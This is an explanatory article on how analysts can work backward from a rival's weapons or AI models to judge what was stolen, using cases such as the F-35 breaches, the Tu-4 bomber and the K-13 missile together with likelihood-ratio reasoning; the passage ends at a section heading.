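# Inferring what an adversary stole from its later weapons and products

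## What a rival's product can reveal about a theft

When a government or company believes that an outsider got into its files but has no reliable record of what was taken, its intelligence or forensic analysts can examine the weapon, machine or software that the rival later builds and reason backward to what was stolen. American analysts have tried this with fighter aircraft and nuclear warheads, and AI developers face the same problem with models that they suspect rivals of copying. The method is second-best to having a complete log of outgoing files.

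The American F-35 fighter programme shows why investigators may need a rival's product to work out what was stolen. In April 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that intruders had broken into computers holding data on the aircraft. Scientific American's *Unknown hackers steal details on U.S. Joint Strike Fighter project*, which relayed the story, reports that the intruders had installed software that encrypted the data as it left, so investigators did not know exactly what had been taken. They knew the rough volume, which the Journal put at "several terabytes", as quoted in Defense Industry Daily's *Reports of Cyberthefts From F-35 Program*. They also knew that the files on flight controls and sensors were on machines with no internet connection. They therefore knew something about the exposure, meaning what an intruder could have reached, whether or not he took it.

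The amount of data stolen is a poor substitute for a list of files. IEEE Spectrum's *US Military System Design Badly Compromised in March Cyber Attack* quotes the Pentagon official William Lynn, who described stolen defence data ranging from specifications for small parts of tanks to aircraft avionics and satellite communications. A traffic count can't distinguish a terabyte of tank-part specifications from a terabyte of data on avionics and satellite communications.

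### Three questions

Whether the rival took anything, what it took, and how much the taken material helped are separate questions. A finished product seldom provides enough evidence to answer all three, though it is easy to treat an answer to one as an answer to all.

Soviet collection of Western technology in the 1970s and 1980s is a useful case for separating the questions, because the United States and its allies obtained Soviet figures on the programme and did not have to rely on the products alone. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) published many of those figures. It also argued for tighter protection of Western technology, so its choice of examples is not neutral, but some of its figures weigh against easy inferences in either direction.

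One example is the KR580IK80A, a Soviet microprocessor. It was a modified version of Intel's 8080A, and its makers had carried over the American part number as well. The chip alone is enough to show that Soviet engineers copied Intel's, but not how they got hold of the original. Soviet collectors could easily acquire Western integrated circuits, so the copy doesn't establish that anyone broke in to get one.

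In the opposite case, a theft leads to no product. On the Office of the Secretary of Defense's figures, Soviet military research projects used about half of the 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware that Moscow acquired each year, and about a fifth of the 100,000 documents. Some 80,000 documents a year therefore went into no military research project. An analyst who looked for the stolen information in the rival's own products or programmes would have found no sign of these documents, and would have been wrong to conclude that they were still safe. Stolen information can also be used in ways that a look-alike would not reveal. The journalist Shane Harris, in a book excerpt that ran as The World's *A huge intelligence screw-up turned the government and private companies into cyberwarfare* (2014), notes that the F-35 intruders hunted for data on how well the airframe stood up to flight and combat.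 Such data would help someone build a similar aircraft, but it would also help someone shoot the original down, and a missile or tactic designed for that purpose need not resemble an F-35.

It is even harder to tell from a product how much the stolen material helped. Documents on the American F-18's fire-control radar gave Soviet designers the technical basis for a new generation of fighter radars. The Soviets estimated that the documents saved them about five years and $55 million of research in 1980 prices. A Western engineer examining one of the Soviet radars might have recognised the borrowed signal-processing methods, but could not have worked out the time saved, because that depends on how long the Soviets would have taken without the documents. Washington learned of the five-year estimate from Soviet paperwork.

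Much of the help left no physical part in the finished machine. The Office of the Secretary of Defense lists the avoidance of major pitfalls among the main benefits to Soviet research, but an opponent can't see in a finished weapon which dead ends its designers skipped. Dates don't settle the matter either. Western technology shortened many individual research projects, yet the Soviets still took about as long to field an advanced weapon, because the gain went into making the weapons more capable. A secret CIA paper of the period called the resulting loss of Western security "difficult-to-measure, but identifiable", and the same is usually true of help inferred from products.

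### Other ways to arrive at a similar product

A resemblance between two products has several possible causes, and theft is one of them. An analyst has to consider at least these:

- Theft, whether through a network or through a person with access. William Bell, a radar specialist at Hughes Aircraft, worked for Polish intelligence from 1978 to 1981.
- Open publication: journals, conference papers, patents, government databases.
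- Purchase of the product, or of the equipment that makes it, sometimes through a front company that hides the real buyer.
- Captured hardware. A weapon lost in battle can be taken apart by anyone who recovers it.
- Hired experts, who bring what they know with them even if they bring no documents.
- A shared supplier that sells the same component, material or data to both sides.
- Independent work on the same problem.

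Open publication deserves more weight than it usually gets. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that about 90 per cent of the documents Moscow acquired each year were unclassified, although proprietary, export or other controls covered 10 to 20 per cent of those. The Soviet space shuttle, which the white paper calls "very similar" to the American one, drew heavily on unclassified documents. NASA documents and contractor studies on airframe design, materials, flight computers and propulsion saved Soviet industry years of research and testing. Anyone who inferred a major espionage success from the shuttle's shape would have overlooked these sources.

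The KGB also collected documents on the American shuttle's systems and heat shielding, so the library was not the only source. A declassified intelligence assessment at the National Archives describes Soviet acquisitions in missile, aircraft and space technology as a mixture of classified items, export-controlled equipment, company secrets and public information. Real programmes acquire technology by several routes, often for a single machine, so a finding that the rival "stole the design" may be true of the heat shield but not the wing.

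The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) reports that the Soviet State Committee for Science and Technology oversaw the legal purchase of uncontrolled Western technology for military purposes, and gave the job to the intelligence services if open or legal means failed. If other collectors behave the same way, analysts should check early whether the rival could have bought a suspicious feature legally. If it could, theft is a less likely explanation, even before anyone compares the designs.

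Hired experts and shared suppliers get less attention than spies, partly because they leave no intrusion to investigate. According to The World, more than a thousand firms worked on the F-35. A subcontractor with two customers can make their products alike without either customer knowing why. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, points out that the architecture of an AI model, the plan of its structure before training begins, is small enough for an engineer to memorise and take to another company.

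Independent work can also produce similar designs, because both sides are solving the same problem under the same constraints. This is called convergent design. Patent litigation gives a rough indication of how common it is, because American patent law does not accept independent invention as a defence, so a patent holder can win without proving copying. In *Copying in Patent Law*, Cotropia and Lemley (2009) took a random sample of complaints to see how many alleged copying anyway. Outside the pharmaceutical industry, 8 of 177 did (4.5 per cent), according to Patent Progress.

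This number counts only allegations of copying, and a plaintiff who doesn't need to prove copying may not allege it. Commercial patents are also public, unlike the drawings of a stealth aircraft. Even so, one party in each case told a court that another's product matched its invention, and very few of them also alleged copying.

### The likelihood ratio

To say how much a resemblance should count, an analyst needs two probabilities, and the likelihood ratio puts one over the other:

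Likelihood ratio = P(sign, if the theft happened) ÷ P(sign, if the theft did not happen)

The analyst estimates the odds of theft from everything else they know, then multiplies those odds by the sign's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the sign if there was a theft divided by the probability of seeing it if there wasn't. A ratio well above 1 favours theft, a ratio well below 1 counts against it, and a ratio near 1 means the sign is almost worthless as evidence, however impressive it looks.

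Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival unveils an aircraft with nearly the same outline as the victim's. The analyst thinks that a rival with the stolen drawings would produce such an outline 95 times in 100. But radar evasion, engine size and the need to carry weapons internally push every designer toward much the same shape, so he thinks that a rival without the drawings would produce it 90 times in 100. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. If he had put the chance of theft at 20 per cent beforehand (odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25), the resemblance raises the odds only to about 0.26, or a chance of 21 per cent.

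Most mistakes with the likelihood ratio are in the denominator, the probability of seeing the feature if there was no theft. People can picture how a thief would end up with the feature, but they find it hard to picture how often an honest designer would, so they tend to leave that out. The denominator also has to cover every route to the product other than theft, including purchase as well as independent design. The Soviet microprocessor's borrowed part number is extremely strong evidence of copying rather than independent design, because no designer working alone would arrive at Intel's numbering by chance. But the ratio is about 1 when comparing stealing the chip with buying it, because a buyer with a specimen can copy it just as faithfully as a thief.

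The possibility that a rival bought a specimen limits how strongly a resemblance can support a claim of theft. Suppose that, if there was no theft, there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival bought a specimen, and that buyers and thieves are equally likely to reproduce a given feature. The feature is then at least a tenth as likely to appear without theft as with it, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 10, even if an independent designer would never have produced the feature. Only evidence from outside the product can raise this limit, by ruling out a purchase.

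### What there is to steal from an AI developer

The same three questions apply to AI models, but a stolen model is less familiar than a stolen aircraft. Today's chatbots run on neural networks, which are layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections. Each connection's strength is a number. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), developers feed the network examples, and when it makes mistakes an algorithm adjusts the connections so that it does better. The main round of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model.

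Model weights are worth stealing because they cost much more to make than to use. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. Someone who has the weights also needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. They may be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights, and RAND estimates that running the model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

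A rival may change a stolen model before using it. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from an existing model's weights and changes them, usually to adapt the model to some task. A fine-tuned stolen model is therefore no longer an exact copy of the victim's file, though it descends from it. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher", which requires the teacher's answers but not access to its weights. Whether or not the practice is lawful or breaches a contract, no weight file leaves the victim's servers, and the student may still sound much like the teacher.

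AI products, too, can resemble each other for innocent reasons. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and two companies that start from the same public model will have related products without either having accessed the other's servers. Companies can also train on the same data, since much of it, as RAND notes, comes from public sources or from commercial aggregators, who are free to sell to more than one customer.

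A thief who steals a model's weights copies them, so nothing goes missing as it would with a stolen prototype. The owner goes on running the unaltered original and may have no reason to check anything. Only a trace of the access or of the data going out could reveal the copying. RAND finds some reassurance in size, since the weights of a leading model run to terabytes and a transfer that large is easier to notice. The F-35 case is a reason to be careful with that argument, because several terabytes left the contractors' networks and their bulk alone did not raise the alarm. According to The World, the intruders were at work for months before anyone noticed, and investigators were still finding missed breaches more than a year later. That theft was spread over several companies and many break-ins, on networks of the 2000s, so it does not show that a developer today would miss a similar transfer.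 Once weights are stolen, the owner cannot take the copy back. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the know-how behind AI models, such as training methods, architectures and ways of preparing data. Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, whereas stolen know-how can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Outsiders can detect some of this know-how from how a model behaves, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign, and another laboratory may come up with the same idea within weeks. A group without the computing power, data and engineers to use a stolen training recipe may gain little from it directly, but it can sell the recipe to a better-equipped company. The product that shows the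 benefit then comes from a company that did not carry out the theft.

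## Choosing features that separate copying from independent design

A diagnostic feature is much more likely to appear in a copy than in an independent design. Analysts learn more from details that the designer could easily have done differently than from outline, size and speed. People tend to notice those three when they compare two machines, but they are usually poor evidence of copying because they follow from what the machines are for.

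### Forced features and free choices

Physics and purpose determine many features of a design, whoever the designer is. Any heat-seeking missile needs a front window that lets infrared light through, so the window is about as likely to appear in an independent design as in a copy, which gives it a likelihood ratio close to 1. The same is true of the outline of a stealth aircraft. Many people have compared the shape of China's J-31 fighter with the F-35's, but the similarity could come from shared requirements rather than copying.

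An arbitrary design choice can be much stronger evidence of copying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a connector can be laid out in 50 equally good ways and that a copyist keeps the original layout 80% of the time. A designer working alone would choose the same layout about 2% of the time. A match therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.02, or 40.

A mismatch is also evidence, but its strength depends on how closely the copyist follows the original. With the same numbers, a different layout has a ratio of 0.20 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.2, which is fair evidence against copying. If the copyist redraws nearly everything and keeps the layout only 5 times in 100, a mismatch has a ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.97, which is almost no evidence either way. A match would still count a little in favour of copying, with a ratio of 0.05 ÷ 0.02, or 2.5.

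Needless details and mistakes can be even stronger evidence of copying, because a designer working independently has a reason to leave them out. But the mistake has to be unusual. If most engineers who tackle a problem make the same mistake, two products can share it without copying.

The ratios for independent features multiply, so two matches at 40 each give 1,600. But features often depend on one another. Once a designer has fixed the spacing of an aircraft's frames, the positions of hundreds of rivets follow, so 300 matching rivets may count as only one match. However high the combined ratio, it is evidence of copying, and the possibility that the adversary bought what it copied still limits the case for theft.

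| Kind of feature | Example | Value as a sign of copying | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual mistake or planted false entry | An invented name in a telephone directory | Highest | Both sides took it from the same third party |
| Detail with no function | A repair patch from one particular aircraft | High | The rival bought or captured a specimen |
| Arbitrary choice among many | Part numbers, wording of commands | Fairly high | An industry standard, or a wish to be compatible |
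| Choice between a few workable solutions | The infrared band a missile looks in | Low to moderate | Both sides used the same published research |
| Feature that physics or purpose forces | A streamlined nose | Almost none | Convergent design |

The order is a rule of thumb, and a feature can move up or down once an analyst knows how many other designers made the same choice.

### The Tu-4 bomber

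Analysts can check which features survive copying by studying confirmed copies. The largest is the Soviet Tu-4, which was copied from the American B-29 bomber. Three B-29s landed at Vladivostok in 1944, and the Soviet government kept them. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to produce an exact copy.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* reports that Tupolev's bureau had instructions to take a B-29 apart in the reverse of the order in which Boeing and its subcontractors had assembled it. Soviet engineers measured and photographed about 105,000 parts and produced 40,000 drawings. The historian Von Hardesty told CBS News that they dismantled the aircraft "almost rivet by rivet". The first Tu-4s left the assembly line in 1947.

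Tupolev's copy of the B-29 differed from the original in ways an inspector could have measured. Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R* gives the standard thickness of the B-29's aluminium skin as a sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 millimetres), which Soviet plants could not produce. Tupolev instead used sheets between 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres thick, and the finished aircraft weighed only 1 per cent more than the American one. He also replaced the machine guns with 23-millimetre cannon.

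The engines differed too. Ingenium's *An American in Moscow* calls them a Soviet design, with cylinders similar to those of an American engine that Soviet factories built under licence. An investigator who inferred theft from the cylinders would have been wrong about the engine, even though the aircraft was a copy.

A copyist changes whatever his factories can't make and whatever he thinks he can improve, so differences in metal gauge, engines and guns are weak evidence of independent work. The Tu-4 kept the B-29's general layout and its remote-controlled gun-aiming system, which Western observers had thought too advanced for Soviet industry. It also kept some details that served no purpose, which have inspired many legends.

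According to Smithsonian magazine, Tupolev approved copying a patch in the fuselage of one B-29, nicknamed Ramp Tramp, and the exact colours of its interior. Tales of copied flak damage on the wings are an exaggeration. The popular story that Soviet workers reproduced a stray hole found in one wing is a legend. It is implausible because the engineers could compare three complete aircraft and the wreckage of a fourth to see whether a hole belonged to the design.

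Tupolev's team could have seen from the same comparison that the patch was a repair. Leonid Kerber, who worked closely with Tupolev, said in a 1991 interview that they copied such things anyway because nobody wanted to give the secret police grounds to accuse the team of disobeying Stalin. This motive is believable, but the history of the project rests largely on Kerber's own account, which first circulated in the early 1970s. There is better evidence for the patch than for the hole, though most of it comes from him.

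A patch can also help show how the copyist got the design. Boeing's drawings would not show a repair to a single aircraft, so a matching patch would suggest that the copyist worked from that aircraft rather than from stolen drawings. A matching wing would not help distinguish the two sources, because it could have been copied from either.

When three Tu-4s flew over Moscow's Tushino airfield in August 1947, they looked so much like B-29s that Western guests took them for the three missing ones. Then a fourth aircraft appeared, a passenger version called the Tu-70, and the guests realised from the count, rather than from any detail of the design, that the Soviets were building their own. The Tu-70 contained parts from the dismantled B-29.

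### The K-13 missile

The Soviet K-13, which NATO called the AA-2 Atoll, is a copy of the American Sidewinder, a missile that steers towards the heat of an aircraft's engine. In September 1958 Taiwanese fighters fired Sidewinders at Chinese jets, and one lodged in a Chinese aircraft without exploding. China later gave the Soviet Union a captured missile, and the K-13 entered limited service in 1960.

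How the Soviets obtained the Sidewinder's design is less certain than that they copied it. Young (2021), in *Freedom's "Flying Snake"*, credits Russian espionage with giving North Vietnam's air force full knowledge of the missile's specifications, citing Ron Westrum's book *Sidewinder*. Westrum names Stig Wennerström, a Swedish colonel who spied for Moscow, as the possible source. The known Soviet accounts mention the captured missile but not Wennerström, though Soviet engineers may have had both the missile and information from him.

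To tell these routes apart, an analyst would need features that a captured missile and a set of plans do not share. Plans give the permitted range of each dimension, which cannot be measured from a single missile. Plans may also cover a later version than the captured missile. If the K-13 had contained an improvement that American engineers made after September 1958, that improvement could not have come from the captured missile.

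Toothman and Loughmiller (1971), in *F-4B and F-8 Flare Effectiveness Against the ATOLL Missile (AA-2)*, call the K-13 "an accurate copy of the early Sidewinder". They worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory and wanted to know whether flares would draw the missile away from American aircraft. In their computer simulation, they calculated the size of a target's image inside the missile's seeker using a formula originally worked out for the Sidewinder.

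That was sensible for planning countermeasures, but an analyst could not cite the simulation as new evidence of copying, because it assumed the resemblance. The K-13's reticle would make a better test. A reticle is a patterned disc that spins in front of the heat sensor so that the signal indicates the target's direction. The K-13's had a checkerboard pattern with 15 rings. Many patterns would work, so a match in the number and arrangement of the squares would be stronger evidence of copying than a match in the missile's shape.

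Even an accurate copy can behave differently from its original. The US Air Force flew the seekers of the Sidewinder and the K-13, its Soviet copy, against the same targets. The Foreign Technology Division's *Have Cargo Captive Flight Tests* (1974) found that infrared countermeasures drew the K-13 off faster than the Sidewinder, because the Soviet seeker followed a moving heat source more quickly.

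The programme also included the Falcon, another American heat-seeking missile, which can serve as a rough control. The Foreign Technology Division put the Falcon's working band at about 4 to 5 microns and the K-13's at about 1.9 to 2.7 microns, a short band that the early Sidewinder also used. Since the two American missiles used different bands, a heat-seeking missile did not have to use the short one. But the band shared by the K-13 and the Sidewinder is at most modest evidence of copying, because engineers in several countries had been familiar with lead sulphide, the usual sensor material for that band, since the Second World War.

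Writers on the K-13 often say that Soviet engineers copied even the part numbers. This claim comes from Westrum, who tells it together with the Wennerström story. It has much weaker support than the borrowed part number on the Soviet version of Intel's 8080A chip, which anyone can read off the component. Another common claim is that technicians could swap parts between the K-13 and the Sidewinder and either combination would work. It usually traces back to the US Navy's museum at China Lake, where engineers developed the Sidewinder. If true, it is very good evidence of copying, because many dimensions have to match before a part will fit, but a museum's account is less reliable than a test report.

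### Copying in court

Civilian disputes over copying have produced similar methods, and courts have ruled on what counts as proof. In *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), a suit against the songwriter Cole Porter, a federal appeals court in New York held that a plaintiff can prove copying without direct evidence by showing access and similarity. Access means the defendant had an opportunity to see or hear the work, much like exposure in an espionage case. Without evidence of access, the similarities must be striking enough to rule out independent creation.

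Evidence of access raises the odds of copying before anyone compares the two works, and the similarity between them then multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio. For years the federal appeals court in California followed an "inverse ratio rule", under which strong proof of access reduced the amount of similarity that a plaintiff had to show. It dropped the rule in 2020, in a case about Led Zeppelin's "Stairway to Heaven". The rule was partly sound, since higher starting odds require less evidence from the comparison. But a feature that is equally likely under copying and independent design has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged however strong the evidence of access is.

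Software cases offer a way to exclude forced features. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), the New York appeals court that had decided *Arnstein* told judges to set aside the parts of a program dictated by efficiency, compatibility with other equipment or industry practice, along with anything in the public domain, and to compare what remained. The court wanted to identify which parts the law protects, not whether anyone copied, but an analyst can use the same list to exclude features that are weak evidence of copying.

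Some publishers plant false entries in their directories and maps so that they can detect copying without waiting for a rival to reproduce a genuine mistake. In the US Supreme Court case *Feist v. Rural* (1991), 1,309 listings in Feist's telephone directory were identical to Rural Telephone's, including four fictitious entries that Rural had inserted to catch copyists. There was no real dispute that Feist had copied, but it won because the court held that copyright does not protect a plain alphabetical list of facts.

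A planted entry can still mislead an analyst. In the 1930s the American map company General Drafting put an invented hamlet called Agloe on its map of New York State. As the story is usually told, the company later found Agloe on a map by its competitor Rand McNally and accused it of copying. Rand McNally replied that there was an Agloe General Store at the spot. The store's owners had taken the name from a map, so a surveyor could now find Agloe there without copying anyone. This risk grows the longer a planted entry has been public.

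Ordinary habits of style can reveal copying, just as a planted entry can. In 2001, Britain's Automobile Association agreed to pay £20 million to settle a claim that it had copied Ordnance Survey maps. The tell-tale features were details of drawing style, such as road widths, rather than deliberate errors.

In January 2003, Cisco sued the Chinese company Huawei in Texas, citing several of the kinds of feature in the table. Both companies made routers, which direct traffic between computer networks. Cisco alleged that Huawei had copied its source code (the human-readable text of its software) and that the two companies' software contained identical bugs. It also pointed to passages in Huawei's user manuals and to the commands that engineers type to control a router.

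The commands are the weakest part of that list. Cisco published them in its manuals and network engineers had learned them, so a competitor had a commercial reason to imitate them and could do so without Cisco's source code. In a later case, a jury found in 2016 that Arista, an American competitor, had a defence for using similar commands because they had become standard in the industry.

A shared bug is harder to explain without copying, since no one gains from reproducing it and it doesn't appear in a manual. The main innocent explanation is that both companies built on the same outside code. An investigator could test this by looking for the bug in routers from other makers. If it turned up there, it would be weak evidence that Huawei copied.

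No court decided whether Cisco's allegations were true. In June 2003 a judge temporarily barred Huawei from using some of the disputed material, and the case ended in 2004 after Huawei agreed to change its commands, manuals and parts of its code. In 2012 Cisco's general counsel, Mark Chandler, published extracts from the report of a neutral expert in the case, who had found one short routine in which even the programmers' comments and the spacing matched. Comments and spacing don't affect how a program runs, so matches in them are strong evidence that someone copied the text itself and didn't just imitate the product. However, Cisco chose which extracts to publish and had an interest in showing that Huawei had copied its code.

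### Two space shuttles

The American and Soviet space shuttles are a familiar example of convergent design, though the Soviets also borrowed. Both orbiters had a wingspan of about 24 metres, a cargo bay about 18 metres long, a blunt nose and a large triangular wing. A vehicle that re-enters the atmosphere at orbital speed needs a blunt, heat-resistant underside, and it needs lift to land on a runway. Once the designers had settled on a reusable glider with a large cargo bay, physics limited them to fairly few shapes.

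But both sides faced the same problem partly because Soviet leaders wanted a vehicle that could match what the American shuttle could do, and set their requirements accordingly. Physics alone did not require the winged shape, since Soviet engineers had considered a wingless craft that would land by parachute. They chose wings knowing what the Americans had done. NASA's published studies and the KGB's collection both helped them, as the American white paper on Soviet acquisitions reported.

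The two designs differ in their launch systems. The American orbiter carried its three main engines in its tail and drew fuel from an external tank. The Soviet orbiter, Buran, had no such engines. It rode on Energia, a large rocket that had four hydrogen-burning engines and could also launch other cargo. The Americans used two solid-fuel boosters, and the Soviets used four that burned liquid fuel. Buran made its only orbital flight in November 1988, with no one on board, and landed automatically.

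Moving the main engines off the orbiter changes its weight, its balance and the structure of its tail, so Soviet engineers could not simply have built it from American drawings. An early Soviet study had kept the engines on the orbiter, but the designers later dropped that layout. The evidence fits a programme that took over the American concept and much American research, then did a great deal of its own engineering. The orbiter's outline alone could not have shown how much came from American work and how much from Soviet work.

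### Writing the list first

Comparing enough features of two complex products will turn up coincidences. Suppose an analyst checks 200 independent features, and an unrelated design has a 2 per cent chance of matching on each. He should expect about four matches, and the chance of at least one is about 98 per cent. If he then reports only the matches, each looks like a 1-in-50 coincidence. Choosing the features before comparing the products avoids this problem.

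1. Ask the victim's engineers for the arbitrary choices, needless details and known mistakes in their own design. They know which decisions could have gone another way. Use files that predate the intrusion where possible, and keep the list secret, or the rival may remove the features.
2. Strike out anything that the victim has published, that a standard requires or that a shared supplier provides.
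3. For each remaining feature, write down how often a copyist would keep it and how often an independent designer would produce it. Record what result would count against copying.
4. Check the same features in unrelated designs, preferably using people who don't know which product is under suspicion.
5. Only then examine the rival's product, and report the features that failed to match along with those that did.

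Photographs of a suspect weapon often circulate before anyone has listed the features to compare. The analyst can then ask engineers who haven't studied the pictures to write the list, or limit it to internal features that the pictures don't show. The analyst can record a striking match noticed later as a lead, but it should not receive the same ratio as a feature that was on the list from the start.

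The number of unrelated designs the analyst checks limits how strong a claim he can make. If he checks 10 and none has the feature, the true rate among independent designs could still be as high as about 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If copyists keep the feature 80 per cent of the time, he can safely claim only that it is about 3 times as likely to appear in a copy as in an independent design. With 100 unrelated designs and no match, the upper limit falls to about 3 per cent and the ratio he can defend rises to about 27.

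Software investigators can often find enough comparisons, and those who study AI models can use control pairs of models whose relationship is already known. Aircraft analysts rarely can do either, because only a handful of countries have built a stealth fighter. They have to rely more on engineers' judgement about how many other solutions would have worked, and should give a range for the ratio instead of a single figure.

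## Comparing the J-31 with the F-35 after the breaches

The Chinese state manufacturer Shenyang Aircraft Corporation first flew its J-31 stealth fighter, also called the FC-31, in October 2012. The reported thefts of F-35 data could explain the J-31's resemblance to the F-35. To test that explanation, an analyst should work out what the thieves got, and when, before looking at the aircraft.

### What the thieves got

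In this table, "taken" means investigators found the stolen material or a government publicly confirmed the theft. "Reported" means the claim depends on unnamed officials or a leaked summary.

| When | F-35 material | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2007 | Whatever was on the contractors' networks | Exposed | Air Force investigators, as told by Shane Harris |
| From 2007 | Several terabytes, including maintenance data | Reported | Unnamed officials, 2009 |
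| By 2011 | Radar module details, engine schematics | Reported | Leaked intelligence slides |
| By March 2012 | Flight test plan | Taken | Su Bin's emails and guilty plea |
| 2016 | Technical data held by an Australian subcontractor | Taken | Australian officials |

The intrusions that the Wall Street Journal described in April 2009 began in 2007 or earlier. According to Scientific American, the intruders copied a large amount of data on the system that diagnoses maintenance problems in flight, and seemed interested in the aircraft's design, performance and electronics. The Conversation, drawing on Harris's book, reports that investigators found repeated breaches at Lockheed Martin, the F-35's main manufacturer, but could not say how many. They judged the damage severe partly because the intruders could move freely through the networks, so that judgement rests partly on what the intruders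 could have taken.

More detail came in January 2015, when the German magazine Der Spiegel published slides leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA). The archive entry for the NSA's *Chinese Exfiltrate Sensitive Military Technology* (2015) dates the slides to 2011. According to The Diplomat, they list the number and types of modules in the F-35's radar, as well as engine schematics that covered ways of cooling gases, the treatment of leading and trailing edges, and maps of heating on the aft deck.

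According to the same slides, China stole 50 terabytes of data. That figure covers thefts from many American programmes, although DefenseMirror's *NSA Claims 50 TB F-35 "Secrets" Stolen by Chinese* (2015) attributed all of it to the F-35. The Washington Free Beacon reported that the stolen data also covered the B-2 bomber and the F-22 fighter, and included nuclear submarine designs, refuelling schedules and the records of 33,000 Air Force officers. The Diplomat gives the F-35's share as "many terabytes", which is consistent with the 2009 report.

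The radar entry seems to conflict with the 2009 report that sensor data was kept on machines with no internet connection. The intruders may have got it from a subcontractor or in a later break-in, and a count of radar modules is much less information than a radar design. The NSA may also have known more than the victims did. The Free Beacon reports that the agency was breaking into foreign intelligence services' networks and collecting what they had stolen. If it did so here, it may have been able to read the files even though the thieves encrypted them on the way out of a contractor's network. That would make the slides better evidence than a newspaper's unnamed sources, but they are still a summary, and the files themselves have not become public.

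### Su Bin's emails

The firmest evidence comes from Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who dealt in aviation equipment. In March 2016 he pleaded guilty in California to conspiring with two people in China to break into American contractors' computers from October 2008 to March 2014. A judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Su Bin*, he admitted that one of the hackers emailed him lists of files the hacker could access. Su marked the ones to steal, the hacker took them, and Su translated some into Chinese.

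These emails make it unusually easy to distinguish files that were exposed from files that were stolen. In January 2010 Su returned a 1,467-page list of files on the C-17, a Boeing military transport, with 146 files and folders highlighted. Everything on the list was exposed, but the list alone doesn't prove that the hackers took any particular file. Counts of the stolen files vary widely. Prosecutors quoted one hacker's claim of 85,000 C-17 files, while The Washington Times (2014) gave the FBI's figure as 630,000. The hackers had a reason to exaggerate because they wanted to sell the material.

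The court papers identify one F-35 document. On 3 May 2012 Su emailed a hacker a flight test plan written partly in English and partly in Chinese. The FBI showed it to John Korstian, the Lockheed engineer who had been responsible for the original plan. In a statement attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016), Korstian compared the two plans. The English text appeared to match his own, but Su's version also had pictures of a modified Boeing 737 that Lockheed used to test the F-35's electronics. Neither the aircraft nor the pictures existed when Korstian finished his plan in August 2001. The team logo and the export certification number on the cover also differed.

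Su's group had therefore obtained a later edition. Prosecutors still could not always tell which company's computers a file had come from, because several contractors worked on the same projects and shared documents.

The plan covered the number of test aircraft, the flying hours, the instruments and the techniques for testing each component. A rival could use it to organise flight tests but could learn little from it about the shape of an aircraft. It also reached Su's correspondent late. Su had the document by 23 March 2012, when he edited it, and the J-31 flew about seven months later, so Shenyang must have settled its layout well before then. An earlier copy could have reached Shenyang by another route, but the emails don't show one.

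Su's group also took material on the F-22. In April 2010 a hacker sent Su photographs of a screen showing a training presentation, more than 140 pages long, on the launcher that pushes missiles out of the F-22's internal weapons bay. The FBI showed five images to the presentation's author.

Journalists have credited Su with much more. Defense News' *Chinese Businessman Pleads Guilty of Spying on F-35 and F-22* (2016) describes an attachment that listed 32 American military projects, and an email that promised to let China "stand easily on the giant's shoulders". The list shows only which projects the group was interested in or claimed to have reached, and the promise was a sales pitch, written before anyone could have known whether it would come true.

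The emails do show that the conspirators addressed reports to the Second Department of the Chinese army's General Staff, according to *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Computer Systems*, the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of Su's sentence. Prosecutors also described the two hackers as military officers. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations was less sure who was in charge, writing in *After a Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Hacking, What's Next* that much of the correspondence made them sound like freelancers. In the facts he admitted, Su did not say that F-35 material had gone to Shenyang or any other fighter manufacturer.

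### The Australian subcontractor and other leaks

In 2017 an official of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, described a breach at a small aerospace firm. iTnews' *Hacked Aussie defence firm lost fighter jet, bomb, ship plans* reports that the firm was "four levels of subcontracting down" from the main contractors and that the attacker had full access to its network. The stolen data covered the F-35, a maritime patrol aircraft, smart bombs and several ships.

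*Hackers Stole Restricted F-35 Data From an Australian Contractor* (Morris, 2017) dates the hack to November 2016, whereas ARN's *Aussie contractor hack saw Joint Strike Fighter plans stolen* reports that the attacker had access for five months of that year. Either way, the breach came about four years after the J-31 first flew, so it can't explain the original design. Australia did not name a culprit. The attacker used a hacking tool that Chinese groups had often used, which suggests who might have done it but doesn't indicate which aircraft benefited.

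F-35 data also leaked without any hacking. In 2014 American authorities arrested Mozaffar Khazaee, who had tried to ship boxes of F-35 manuals and engine diagrams to Iran, and Yu Long, a Chinese citizen carrying proprietary information on titanium. The Conversation lists both cases and a third from 2001, when a thief in London stole a British officer's laptop containing details of the programme. The British government later recovered the laptop. So even if a rival did learn something about the F-35, it might not have come from a computer intrusion.

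### What officials said was safe

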